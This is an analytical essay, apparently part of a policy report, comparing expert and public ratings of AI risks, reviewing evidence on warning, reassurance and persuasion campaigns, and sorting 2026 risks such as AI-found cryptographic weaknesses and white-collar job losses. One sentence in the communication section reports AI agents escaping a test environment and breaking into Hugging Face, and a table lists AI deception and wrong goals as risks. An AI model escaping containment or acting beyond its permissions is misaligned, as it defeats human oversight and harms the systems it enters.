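The size of a gap between expert and public ratings doesn't show how important it is. The largest difference in likelihood ratings, 62 points, was over whether AI will be humorous.

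### How big does a gap have to be?

In the abstract of the published version, Brauner et al. list medical diagnosis and criminal use as areas where experts and the public converge, and justice and political decision-making as points of tension. The preprint's ratings don't clearly support this division. Experts gave AI medical diagnosis a value of 61 and the public gave it 16, a gap of 45 points. For AI making political decisions, the values were −29 and −50, a gap of only 21. Both groups rated AI diagnosis positively and AI political decision-making negatively, so they agree about both if only the sign counts. Whether a scenario counts as a point of tension depends on which ratings the mapper compares, and on whether the mapper looks at their size or their sign.

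Some of the gaps may also be chance. Each participant rated a random 15 of the 71 scenarios, so an average expert rating comes from only about 119 × 15/71 = 25 people. The equivalent number for the public is about 235. In the 2023 survey, the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers spread around the average) was typically about 60 points. If answers varied as much here, the margin of error on a gap would be roughly:

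1.96 × 60 × √(1/25 + 1/235) ≈ 25 points

By that rough standard, the gap on medical diagnosis is probably real, but the gap on political decisions may not be. The ministry could reasonably ignore gaps under 25 points until someone surveys more experts.

### Are the public more worried?

In October 2023, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered voters in the United States about 18 harmful scenarios, ranging from loss of privacy to human extinction (*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, 2024). Participants estimated the probability of each scenario happening within "a decade or two" and rated its impact from negligible to catastrophic. Voters rated both probability and impact higher than experts did.

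In the German study, by contrast, experts found the scenarios likelier overall, but its list differed and included many benefits and everyday uses, which experts expected more than the public did. The German public also gave higher ratings than experts to the most extreme outcomes. It put the likelihood of AI destroying humanity at −20, compared with −76 among experts. Together, the two surveys suggest that experts expect AI to do more and the public is readier to expect a disaster.

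American experts and voters both considered existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging. Voters differed most from experts on misuse, such as terrorists using AI to build weapons, which they thought was more likely and much more damaging than experts did.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that people who disagree about a scenario's likelihood should look more closely at the causes of the harm, while people who disagree about its impact should look at what would happen afterwards. For an AI-designed virus, a disagreement about likelihood would lead them to discuss whether AI gives terrorists much help. A disagreement about impact would lead them to discuss how far the virus would spread and whether hospitals could cope. Having two ratings therefore helps the mapper find the source of a disagreement more easily than a single score for "concern" would.

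Mappers should still check the exact questions before combining the ratings. In the scenario about a global shift of power, participants first estimated the chance that an advantage in AI would create a power imbalance favouring authoritarianism, then rated the impact of "losing an AI race". A country could lose a race to a democratic ally, so multiplying the two answers wouldn't give the expected harm from either event.

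### Who do people want to act?

The American survey also asked who should manage most of the risks. More than half of both voters and experts chose a single answer that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose the companies, so fewer than a quarter of voters chose national governments. Voters were warier of national governments than experts were, and more eager to slow AI development.

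This is awkward for a national ministry, because people who want action on AI may not want the ministry to take it. But the question was about advanced AI in general and allowed only one answer. Someone who wants a treaty on superintelligence might be happy for a national regulator to deal with bank fraud. A scenario map needs answers about particular measures for particular scenarios, which this survey doesn't provide.

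Polls about whole areas of life can also combine separate expectations into one answer. *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026) describes a 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, which found a gap of about 30 points in optimism about jobs. In the German study, experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, and also that it would create many. A poll that asks only whether people are optimistic about jobs can't separate these two expectations.

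### What would mitigation achieve?

Unlike these surveys, the Delphi study that Noetel reports asked people to rate scenarios twice, once with new safety measures and once without, but it included only experts. It ran from September to November 2025, with 272 participants from 37 countries and three rounds of questions. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

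For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this once for *business as usual*, with no further measures aimed at AI, and once for *pragmatic mitigations*, in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

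| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Races between developers or countries | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigation, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 fell below 5%.

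The largest reductions were about 10 percentage points, for dangerous capabilities and for races. The researchers also converted the answers to an average severity from 1 to 5. On that scale, the reductions ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 points, with a median of 0.44. So the experts thought mitigation would help with everything by fairly similar amounts.

These reductions may not be a reliable estimate of *r* in the action threshold, the share of the loss that a measure would avert. Noetel warns against reading them simply as tractability, meaning how easy a risk is to reduce. The experts may have thought that the worst risks were the easiest to reduce, or they may have known that work on those risks had already begun. The larger reductions may also reflect higher starting points, since a risk that starts at 21% has more room to fall than one that starts at 10%. The study can't separate these explanations.

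The table gives some support to the third. Mitigation cuts the chance of catastrophe by similar proportions in four scenarios: 44% for dangerous capabilities, 43% for weapons, 39% for concentration of power and about 47% for AI with the wrong goals. The differences in percentage points come partly from the different starting levels. The cut for races is larger, at about 58%.

Even a correct proportion wouldn't help the ministry choose a law. The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so one expert may have imagined a licensing system and another a voluntary code. The researchers also didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost. The ministry would need ratings of particular measures, which Noetel proposes collecting in a separate Delphi study.

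The percentages are also hard to compare. Treating a million deaths and $100 billion as the same level of harm implies a value of $100,000 per life, far below the figures that regulators in rich countries use. The researchers accept that their thresholds may not be equivalent. Environmental harm and weapons are both at 12%, but the two risks are not equally bad if experts were thinking about money for the first and deaths for the second.

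The individual risks can't simply be added up to get the overall chance of a catastrophe. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. But the experts didn't estimate that overall chance, and the risks are probably connected. For example, an AI-designed virus could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

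### Who is exposed and who is responsible?

The Delphi study's ratings of vulnerability and responsibility may be more useful for choosing between policy and public communication. On scales from 1 to 5, the experts gave AI users and affected members of the public a median vulnerability of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. For most risks, they rated the affected public's responsibility at only 2 or 3. They gave governments, regulators, standards bodies and developers of general-purpose AI a 4 or 5 for responsibility. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

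If that is right, advice on self-protection is a weak response to most of the 24 risks, and communication would be better used to build support for rules. But the rating combined who is able to act, who ought to act and whose failure would cause the harm. A bank customer can ring back before sending money, but an expert might still give the customer a low score because the bank ought to have stopped the payment. The ministry would have to ask separately whether people can protect themselves before it dropped the campaign.

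### Which experts?

A perception gap depends as much on the choice of experts as on the public. The three comparisons used different people:

| Study | Who counted as an expert | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Brauner and colleagues | Academics working on AI | Mostly from Germany and the Netherlands |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Authors at three leading machine-learning conferences | 118 of the 8,000 people contacted finished the survey |
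| Noetel | People with experience or publications in AI risk and governance | 79% from Europe or North America; worried people may have been likelier to join |

Someone who writes papers on image recognition may know little about terrorism or labour markets. Specialists in AI risk know more about the dangers, but they may have chosen the field because they were already worried. Noetel also notes that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

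The choice of experts can change the direction of the gap. The public looks alarmed compared with the German academics, who thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity. The same public might look calm compared with the Delphi panel, which gave AI with the wrong goals about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The questions were too different for a direct comparison, but a ministry that consults only one kind of expert could run a campaign to reassure the public when another kind would have advised a warning.

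Experts' views on a single risk can also differ by profession. For *On the same page?*, Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 100 academics, fact checkers and journalists in Europe who work against disinformation. The fact checkers were more confident than the academics about dealing with AI-generated disinformation.

Averages can also hide divisions within a group. Respondents to the 2023 German survey disagreed widely about the value of AI creating more jobs. The average was −8, close to neutral, but the standard deviation was 76, about what it would be if equal numbers of people had picked each of the four answers. The Delphi experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. An average of 21.5% could mean that everyone is moderately worried, or that half the panel said 3% and the other half 40%. If the threshold for passing a law were 15%, the average would exceed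 it even though half of that divided panel would be far below it. Whoever maps the scenarios should therefore ask for the full spread of answers.

### Can a gap show who is mistaken?

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that voters may overestimate some risks because terrorism and similar subjects are frightening, but that experts may underestimate risks that their own work helps to create. They call it "indeterminate" which explanation is right, whereas officials often assume that the experts are right and the public needs educating.

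Some of these disagreements will resolve with time. In the German study, the public rated the likelihood of AI independently writing scientific articles within ten years at 44, and experts rated it at 19. After AI's mathematical results in 2026, the public's rating looks better. The gap is close to the margin of error, so it is weak evidence about the two groups in general, but a campaign to correct the public on this point would now look mistaken.

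In other cases, both groups may be right. The German study's risk question was about risk "for you personally". On AI threatening their careers, experts gave a risk of −13 and the public gave 15. An academic who works on AI may really have less to fear than an office clerk. (The researchers also asked about risk to society, but left it out of the analysis because the answers followed personal risk so closely.)

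Experts and the public also weigh risk and benefit differently. Brauner and colleagues found that the public gave risk about half the weight it gave benefit when forming an overall judgement, while experts gave it about a third. No experiment can show which weight is correct, so if the ministry traces a gap to this difference, the disagreement is about values.

These ratings are also too imprecise to represent the size of a loss. When asked how good or bad each development would be if it came true, the public rated criminal misuse at −66 and the destruction of humanity at −43, yet few people can believe that criminal misuse is worse than extinction. Brauner and colleagues describe the answers as quick emotional evaluations. This makes them useful for writing messages but unsuitable for cost–benefit calculations. The likelihood ratings can't be used in the action threshold either, because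 a scale score such as −20 doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

Experts and the public differ on loss of control mainly in how likely they think it is, so the ministry should first ask what experts base their lower rating on. If they have test results that the public hasn't seen, it makes sense for the ministry to communicate by publishing them. If they are relying on theory, a reassuring campaign would overstate their certainty, and the ministry would do better to explain what nobody knows yet.

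## Can public communication do what the sort asks of it?

When the ministry marks an entry "communication", it is relying on a message to work. The aim may be to warn, reassure or instruct people, or to build support for a law, and the evidence differs for each. Messages can change what people say they believe, at least for a while, but researchers have had much less success in changing what people do.

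### Warning people

The largest experiments on AI warnings, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential dangers, another about its present harms and the third about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

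The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and by 0.25 in another. These increases are about 7% and 6% of the scale's length, a reasonable effect for five headlines. But the researchers measured the effect in the same survey that showed the headlines, so nobody knows how long it lasted.

Concrete cases seem to help. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of American focus groups in which people rated messages as they listened. In July, the script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the August round, details emerged of how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging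 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story, and both liberals and conservatives began to take catastrophic risks seriously.

The groups were small, though, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, for example, because users didn't think it applied to them. A fictional case can also be persuasive. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the most compelling of several stories was about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, and it was the only one that hadn't come from the news.

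People can believe a warning about AI without making AI a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. About 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, and they made up about nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Repeating the warning to them would be pointless because they already believe it.

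### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics say extinction warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. If people had a fixed amount of concern, every warning on a scenario map would reduce their concern about other risks.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this. In the first, people who read the existential headlines rated AI as slightly *more* capable of causing present harms. In the second, those who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without a correction, about three would look significant by chance even if none were true. The third experiment, with 4,800 people,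 found no significant change in the rated impact of present harms.

Overall, they found no consistent distraction. People in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

The result is about what individuals think after reading a few headlines. A person can become more worried about two risks at once, but a parliamentary committee has limited time to spend on them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, makes this distinction and says the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A ministry can therefore warn the public about more than one risk without much fear of confusing them, but it still has to divide a limited staff between those risks.

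### Reassuring people

There are fewer trials of reassurance, and most measure support for AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people that scientists agreed made them more supportive of AI with social benefits. That approach is available only where scientists agree. They plainly don't agree about loss of control, so a message claiming a consensus on it would be false.

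Modest promises seem to reassure people better than grand ones. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), a report by the consultancy Teneo on how to win the argument for AI, includes a randomised survey of 2,004 British adults. Shorter waiting times and better service in the National Health Service persuaded them more than dramatic visions of a transformed society. Engagious also tried an optimistic script and found it weak. Listeners didn't believe its promises of miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy, or that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor for their children.

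None of this shows whether the ministry could calm customers who are too frightened to bank online. Someone can like the idea of shorter hospital queues and still be afraid of a cloned voice on the phone. Some fear may also be useful. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people in a British study deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. Some of them may be overcautious, but the ministry would have to know which ones before reassuring them.

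### Instructing people

Instructions matter most for the scam messages, since the ministry is relying on customers to ring back. The closest evidence is discouraging. In a trial published in 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues sent simulated scam emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months, and gave randomly chosen staff training when they fell for one. The failure rates of trained and untrained staff differed by less than two percentage points.

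Ringing a bank before sending money is a different task from spotting a bad link, and may be easier to remember. But if the ministry's $4 million campaign averted only 2% of the extra losses, instead of the 10% assumed earlier, its action threshold would rise from 8% to 4/(0.02 × 500) = 40%. The optimist, whose estimate is 20%, would then reject the campaign as well as the payment hold. The ministry should therefore test the advice on some randomly chosen customers before paying to send it to everyone.

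General warnings about fakes can also make people distrust real content. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and P. M. Aronow found in 2022 that telling people about *deepfakes*, realistic videos made or altered with AI, didn't help them spot the fakes but made them more likely to think real videos were fake. Labels on AI-generated content can have a similar effect. In two experiments with 4,976 people, published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi put an "AI-generated" label on news headlines. People rated the labeled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them.

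Lessons in spotting falsehoods have a mixed record. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in 2020 that a short list of tips helped Americans, and well-educated Indians, to tell mainstream news from false news. The improvement was still measurable some weeks later among the Americans but not among the Indians, and people in a largely rural part of northern India didn't improve. Those tips concerned false news in general. Tips for spotting AI may go out of date quickly, as the advice about spelling mistakes did. The advice to ring back should last longer because customers can follow it without judging whether a message looks genuine.

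A government can also force companies to provide the information, but this only works if people read it. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that *mandated disclosure*, from loan terms to medical consent forms, usually fails because people don't read the documents, don't understand them or don't use them when they decide.

Simple disclosures have sometimes done better. After Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and fewer people fell ill, although later researchers disputed the finding on illness. A restaurant with a C in its window has a reason to clean the kitchen even if few diners look at the grade. A published league table of fraud losses by bank might work the same way, without requiring customers to become experts on fraud.

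### Building support for a law

Trippenbach, Scala and two colleagues wanted the public to demand stronger AI laws, and in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (November 2025) they tested which messages would help. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked which would make people most likely to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

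The method is called *maximum difference scaling*. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "least" picks from its "most" picks. If a message appears 100 times and people pick it as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 10 times, its score is +30. A score of zero means that people picked the message as most and least compelling equally often.

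| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest; strongest among Trump voters and the oldest people |
| Mental health | Pulled down by one message; the other two averaged about zero |
| Inequality | Weak overall; did best among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average |

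According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group. The more careful account in the results section places it last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak result. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They concede that nobody has tested these explanations directly on AI messages. The result for weapons also suggests that mass death isn't off-putting in itself, since people liked those messages better, perhaps because a weapon is easier to picture than a loss of control.

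The method shows only which messages people prefer to others. Someone who would sign a petition on all four messages still has to call one the least compelling, and so does someone who would sign none. Extinction could therefore come last and still persuade many people. With three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can also lower a theme's ranking a lot, as it did for mental health.

Other polls make extinction look like a stronger argument. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, reports in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* that respondents rated extinction among the top reasons not to develop advanced AI. The two results are compatible, because the risk of extinction may lead people to oppose a technology without prompting them to write to a politician this week.

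A campaign may not need to settle that question. Engagious found that people supported six specific measures, including incident reporting and a way to switch off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked the specific measures better than "more regulation", which made them think of bureaucrats. *UK Compass*, a study of British voters, tested five policy messages and also found that the strongest were specific, naming who was responsible and what should be done.

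Informing people about a rule may not lead them to support it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found in survey data that interest in AI predicted awareness of European Union rules, but support for legal requirements was more closely associated with trust, perceived risk and whether people thought the existing rules were adequate. These correlations can't show that a campaign would change anyone's mind, but they suggest that a leaflet explaining the payment hold could inform customers without gaining their support.

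### From a survey answer to an action

In their test, Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to predict what would move them, and people are poor at this. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a study in which people said they wanted gentle, polite messages about climate change. But when the researchers tried different messages on 350,000 Facebook users, urgent messages that discussed local floods and told people what to do worked better.

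Stronger feelings don't always lead to action. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or one of two versions of an AI-generated letter from the future, one of them written as if by their own child. Both versions increased concern for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations to an environmental charity.

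The jobs theme, which won the AI test, may have the same weakness. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their work but rarely connected the danger to politics, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

A British trial came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026. The trial measured people's willingness to act after they had read about AI harms. Environmental damage scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scores are relative, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure covers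 all of them together, so it doesn't show which harm led people to sign.

Extinction was a weak message in both tests, but the results for jobs differed: they ranked first in America and well below the environment in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues hadn't included the environment among their themes. The "best" message in a test is only the best of those tested, in one country and one month.

The post also compares two events from early 2026. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London. A petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. This fits the trial, but signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a march, and the townspeople had a local decision they could realistically change. Social Change Lab had warned in its Manifund funding proposal,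 *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages might work in an experiment and fail outside it.

### Are communication and policy stages of one process?

Many campaigners would object to sorting risks into "policy" and "communication". In their view, communication works largely by creating demand for a law, so the two are steps in the same process rather than alternatives.

Public pressure has helped to produce laws before. Molly Russell, a British teenager, died after seeing harmful material on social media, and her father's campaign helped to produce the Online Safety Act. The LessWrong post argues that public concern for children has since protected the Act from repeal, despite a petition with more than half a million signatures. In California, the Cambridge Analytica data scandal increased support for a ballot measure on privacy. Legislators passed a weaker law within a week to keep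 the measure off the ballot, and about 20 states have since copied that law.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect something similar for AI. Worry about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability, which would also help against larger dangers. They call this pathway plausible but not automatic, since politicians might settle for parental controls. Rose (2026), in *A Strategic Opportunity On AI*, suggests a more direct connection. After a departing Anthropic insider warned of extinction and AI leaders began to call for a pause, Rose urged campaigners to demand a moratorium on new data centres.

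But communication can protect people without a change in policy. A customer who rings back is safer tonight, whatever parliament does. The public can also want a law for years without getting one. The LessWrong post cites polls in which 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator, while the government's AI bill has stalled. It also cites American gun control, saying that no federal law followed the Parkland school shooting. In fact, Congress passed a modest law in 2022, but the marchers' main demands remain unmet.

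Laws can also pass without much public pressure. In July 2026, Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to require yearly independent audits of leading AI developers. According to the post, this and similar state laws passed largely without public mobilisation. In Britain, a campaign group with three staff spoke directly to parliamentarians and persuaded more than 100 of them to back AI safety measures.

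The objection is therefore right about one of the four aims. Building support has no value apart from the law it supports, and a small extension of the threshold rule shows why. Suppose a campaign costs *k* and raises the chance that a law passes by *s*. With the earlier symbols, the campaign is worthwhile if

s(prL − c) > k

The law that costs 1.5 and averts 30% of a loss of 100 is worth 0.2 × 30 − 1.5 = 4.5 to a pessimist who puts the danger at 20%. A campaign that makes the law five percentage points more likely to pass is therefore worth up to 0.225 to the pessimist. For an optimist who puts the danger at 1%, the law is worth 0.01 × 30 − 1.5 = −1.2, so the campaign would do harm even if it were free.

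Opponents of a law will also oppose a campaign to build support for it, but both sides may accept an instruction or a warning. Campaigns for a law therefore belong in the map's policy column, next to the law they are meant to help. The communication column can then hold messages that are useful with or without a law.

### Is it honest to choose messages by their effect?

If a campaigner worries most about extinction but talks about children because that message does better in the tests, the public may misjudge which risks are large. Trippenbach and colleagues give this objection some support. They note that a vivid case leads people to think such cases are more common than they are, but still recommend using vivid stories of present harms "regardless of how common they may be".

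The campaigners answer that the present harms are real and that people are entitled to act on them. The LessWrong post says that starting with everyday harms doesn't abandon the larger risks, because concerns accumulate and a parent who starts out worried about chatbots may go on to learn about the rest. It also calls for a public that understands its own demands. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* similarly notes that climate campaigners made a global problem tangible by connecting it to local ones such as traffic pollution. Hoes and Gilardi's results offer some support, since people can evidently worry about present harms and larger risks at once.

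That answer is convincing when the advertised harm would justify the measure by itself. A parent who backs audits of children's chatbots gets what the campaign promised, even if the audits later catch something worse. It is less convincing when the harm is a pretext. Many people who oppose data centres worry about water and electricity bills. Rose wants a moratorium to slow AI down, and says so openly. A campaigner who hid that purpose from residents would be misleading them, even if every statement about their water was true.

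Companies and consultancies that promote AI face the same question. Teneo also researched which arguments would win people over, and shorter waiting times don't measure how safe AI is.

A ministry has more reason to be careful than a campaign group, because it will need people to believe its next safety warning. It could choose which subjects to raise based on the size of the risk, and use message tests only to choose the wording. It could also say how often a harm occurs whenever it tells a victim's story. It would lose some influence by doing this. Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its presentation, so a ministry that refuses to choose themes by their appeal loses much of the benefit of testing.

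## What happens when actual AI risks are sorted?

Six real risks from 2026 are a harder test of the method than the scam messages, because imaginary figures can always be made to fit. Each case below covers what optimists and pessimists expect, the latest evidence, who can prevent the harm, which class the risk falls into (policy, communication, both or neither) and what would change its class. The classes only illustrate the method. No government or research group seems to have sorted these risks this way, and a reasonable reader could place several of them differently.

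### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

In this scenario, AI finds flaws in the encryption that protects bank accounts, websites and state secrets, and an attacker exploits them before the owners have replaced that encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that the internet relies on. The companies named no algorithms and published no methods, but said the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand a future quantum computer.

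In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking old cryptographic algorithms, because the world is already replacing them (quoted in Willison, 2026). The attacks known then, described in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, targeted a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of a common cipher, and affected no system in use. The December findings do affect algorithms in use, but Green's argument still works as long as the replacements resist attack.

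The pessimist worries about the time before the replacement is finished. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a press release in which America's National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. A secret sent today could therefore leak in 2029, even if nobody can break the encryption now. So the two sides agree on the measure and disagree mainly about how soon someone hostile will find the same weaknesses.

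The companies and agencies that run the systems can prevent the harm, but the public can do almost nothing, so officials told the two audiences different things. On 2 December, the NSA and two other offices jointly told the public that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" in the advances. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

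Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the same approach a day later. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery and said people generally "should not worry about their bank account security". He also told organisations that the deadlines for switching "aren't optional". The reassurance rested partly on facts that outsiders could check. Post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and people whose devices update automatically will get the new protection without doing anything.

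This risk belongs under "both" because operators need rules and deadlines, while everyone else needs reassurance and a single instruction to leave automatic updates on. The policy half has wide support. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's guidance within hours.

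The communication half is easier to dispute, because nobody outside a small circle can check whether the threat is as remote as officials say. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that official silence left people relying on conflicting hints. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, which had been briefed, advised people to assume that both main kinds of web encryption were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption but still said businesses should move quickly. A reader who agrees with Soghoian would keep the policy half and replace the reassurance with a fuller explanation.

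How fast to switch is also open to argument. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, while the British timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Soghoian warns that a rushed switch costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down.

Restrictions on AI research into cryptography also need their own row on the map, because someone can support the switch and oppose the restrictions. According to a Reuters report that Soghoian cites, the NSA has already halted the companies' research in this area and proposed security clearances and a "first look" at findings for any research that continues. In their joint statement, the two companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

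If criminals obtained a working attack, officials would have to stop reassuring people and tell them what to do. If AI found a serious flaw in the new standards, there would be much less reason to switch to them.

### White-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a non-profit that funds job programmes. Irwin and Brown (2026) give the main figures in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the other 800,000 are jobs that employers would have added on the old trend. The report's researchers say the gap comes from firms not hiring workers, rather than laying them off. They caution that higher interest rates and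 the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

Optimists can point out that AI has not caused mass job losses so far. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, says that people in the technology industry take mass displacement on faith, mostly without concrete arguments. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compared unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026 with that of recent graduates in earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. It found no significant increase, even when it counted people who wanted a job but fell outside the official definition of unemployment.

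The pessimist replies that unemployment is the wrong thing to measure. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that among new graduates most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. A law graduate who takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, so this finding and Fairlie and Wu's could both be right, especially since Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers graduates of every subject. The pessimist also argues that the danger is only delayed. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects another year of little hiring or firing, with the layoffs delayed.

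The risk that AI reduces entry-level hiring seems to need policy, because graduates can choose a different career but can't make firms hire. Each firm saves money by letting AI do the routine work and leaving other firms to train the juniors it will need in ten years. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Career advice is a weak alternative because nobody knows which careers will be safe, so it could go out of date before the students graduate.

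It is harder to decide how much policy is needed. ITIF wanted only general help for displaced office workers. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers today. Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser whom Irwin and Brown quote, would go further and use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services.

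There is also some doubt about who would act. *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that Raimondo, who co-founded RAISE US, has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will address the problem. RAISE US is working with states and large employers instead. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the group's partners. The group therefore has ties to the companies whose products may be causing the harm, and it also has a programme to promote.

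A fall in interest rates may be the best test of whether AI is the main cause of the gap. If white-collar hiring then recovers, AI probably was not the main cause, and there would be little left for a programme built around AI to address.

### When does the jobs entry change class?

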